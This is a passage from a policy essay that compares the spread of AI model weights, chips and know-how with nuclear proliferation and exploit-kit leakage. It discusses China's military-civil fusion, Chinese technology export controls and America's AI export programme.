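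Government suppliers tend to be more selective about whom they help. France had a reason to help Israel but no comparable reason to help Libya. A seller who only wants money doesn't need such a reason, and Khan approached at least four countries. A government can supply things most firms can't, though, as China did with its gift of enriched uranium. Commercial leakage probably reaches more recipients, while state assistance has usually given each one more.

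### What carries over to files

Controls on nuclear equipment work partly because every plant takes years to build. If export controls stopped nine of ten countries from getting an enrichment plant, the tenth could help the others, as Pakistan did, but somebody would have to manufacture thousands more centrifuges, and each shipment would give inspectors another chance to detect it. If the item were a file of model weights, the tenth country could send copies to the other nine in an afternoon. Stopping 90% of transfers, which would be a success with centrifuges, may therefore be close to a failure with weights.

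Governments could divert the *BBC China* because its cargo was physical, but model weights can be sent as files. The nuclear example fits chips much better than models, because chips travel by ship and aircraft and few companies can make the best ones. A cartel of chip suppliers could in principle restrict exports as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did, as long as China's own chips remained inferior.

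Know-how lies somewhere in between. Libya had centrifuge parts and a bomb design but never ran an enrichment plant, because it lacked the engineers to put everything together. A stolen training method can likewise be useless to a group without the engineers to apply it.

Hacking tools are the closest comparison to model weights, because both are files. Google tracked an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna through 2025. A surveillance company's customer used it first, in carefully targeted operations. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians, and finally a criminal group working from China used it on a large scale. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between them, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that L3Harris had probably built the tools, but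 nobody has shown that Williams sold them.

Coruna passed from a paying customer to spies to thieves within a year, which suggests that choosing a trustworthy first recipient for a file gives little protection. France could give Israel a plutonium plant without worrying that Egypt would soon have the same one. But a government that gave an ally the weights of a powerful model would have to assume that its enemies might get them, so it would do better to offer access to a running copy.

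However, an exploit stops working on a phone once Apple fixes the flaw it relies on and the user installs the update. A model that can find new flaws doesn't expire in the same way, though it matters less as defenders get better models. Williams's buyer also had a reason to stay in touch with him, because the tools needed updating, and the continuing contracts and payments gave investigators more to find. A buyer of model weights doesn't need to contact the seller again.

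Gheorghe's point about buyers applies almost unchanged to access. Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, as a buyer would in a market with several suppliers. A common standard for checking customers would help, as common safeguards did, but the companies may not be able to create one themselves because an agreement among competitors about whom to refuse could break competition law. Governments ran the nuclear cartel and would probably have to organise this agreement too. It would also have to include China, whose developers give away models that are good enough for many buyers.

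### China's military-civil fusion

Commercial leakage and state-led proliferation can overlap, because a seller with commercial motives may supply a buyer acting for a state. Toshiba Machine wanted revenue, while the agency that bought its machines was carrying out Soviet policy. Cadence's sales staff wanted to keep a customer that was a military university. Penalties for the seller would have been useful in either case, but the buyer would have looked for another seller.

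With many Chinese buyers of AI technology, it is unclear whether the buyer is acting commercially or for the state. The Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion aims to get the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, under his leadership, to direct it. Officials open military contracts to private firms, fund joint laboratories and encourage universities to do defence research. A law passed in 2017 also obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

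An American firm might sell technology to a civilian company in China whose managers only want a better product, and the Chinese army might obtain it years later without either company having planned this. Congressman John Moolenaar had this route in mind when he argued that Nvidia's help to DeepSeek had strengthened the Chinese military.

The policy makes such a transfer more likely, but it doesn't prove that one has happened. If the government has to encourage private firms to take military work, it can't already command all of them. Some will see defence contracts as slow, badly paid and likely to get them onto an American blacklist. If exporters treated every Chinese company as part of the army, they would have no reason to check carefully whether customers like CSCC really are.

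American developers also work for their own armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each. The most important difference is how easily a firm can refuse. Anthropic has argued publicly with the Department of War, which a Chinese developer would hardly dare to do with its own military. But the department responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, so American firms can also face consequences for refusing.

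### Chinese limits on outbound technology

China also restricts what its companies may send abroad. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance then needed official permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable. In September 2025 Chinese officials said a deal for the American business would include a licence to use the algorithm.

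The Chinese government has similarly tried to restrict the spread of know-how. According to press reports in early 2025, it advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, complied with export control rules. In both cases companies or their staff had commercial reasons to deal with foreigners, and officials discouraged or reviewed those dealings.

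The same officials have let DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish model weights that anyone can use, including the American armed forces. The companies have their own reasons for publishing, as Z.ai's trouble selling access abroad shows, and there is no public evidence that the government orders these releases. But a government that can hold up the sale of a recommendation algorithm could presumably stop a developer from posting its best model, so its inaction may be a choice.

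Kroenig's argument suggests why China's government might choose to let firms release their models. If the spread of a capability hurts the leading state most, a state in second place can gain by letting it spread. A free Chinese model takes customers from American companies and gives other countries an alternative to them, while China gives up little that the United States doesn't already have. The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, and China's government may simply want the prestige or cheaper AI for its factories. The government's calculation would also change if Chinese models took the lead. Firms might then suddenly change what they publish even though their commercial incentives were the same, which would be good evidence that the state had been deciding all along.

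American agencies claim that Beijing probably knew about large-scale distillation, but this also leaves unclear whether the Chinese government is directing the work or only tolerating it. The difference matters mainly for the remedy. Blocking accounts and sanctioning particular firms may be enough if the government is only tolerating distillation, but if it is directing the work, it can supply new accounts, money and legal protection as fast as the old ones disappear.

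### America's programme to promote AI exports

The United States actively promotes commercial AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government chooses which proposals to support, and can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order presents the programme as a way to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

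Such a sale fits both definitions in the comparison above. Companies take part to make money, and the government picks packages and destinations to gain influence. The sale closely resembles the civilian nuclear trade that Fuhrmann (2009) studied in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*. Governments supplied reactors to strengthen alliances and win over the enemies of their enemies, and Fuhrmann found very little sign that concern about proliferation had guided those choices.

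Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in the 1950s to share nuclear technology for civilian use, is a discouraging precedent. Under it the United States gave Iran, then an ally, a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it. After the 1979 revolution, the reactor belonged to a hostile government. The same could happen to an AI package supplied to an ally, although the supplier could at least stop updating the models and refuse to replace the chips.

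The promoters reasonably answer that these countries will buy AI from somebody. If the United States supplies it, the contract can require American operators, guarded buildings and checks on customers, as the plan for Stargate UAE does. A Chinese supplier might require none of these, and a country that downloads an open-weight model accepts no conditions. Gheorghe describes great powers using nuclear exports in this way when they couldn't form a cartel, to control what changed hands and to learn what buyers intended. But the argument holds only if the conditions survive the negotiations, and a buyer who can turn to China is in a good position to get them relaxed.

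The government's motives aren't purely strategic either. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was much better than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. Officials normally weigh the danger of an export against the seller's lost income, but a share of the proceeds also gives the government some of the seller's incentive to sell more. The sum is tiny compared with the federal budget, so it probably didn't drive the decision. But Wellerstein's objection applies here too, because the money may matter a good deal to the officials who can point to it as an achievement.

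The Commerce Department now promotes AI exports as well as policing them. Exporters may benefit from having one department that understands both jobs. But an official who rejects an export package because the foreign site is badly guarded also reduces the exports that the department's leaders have promised the president.
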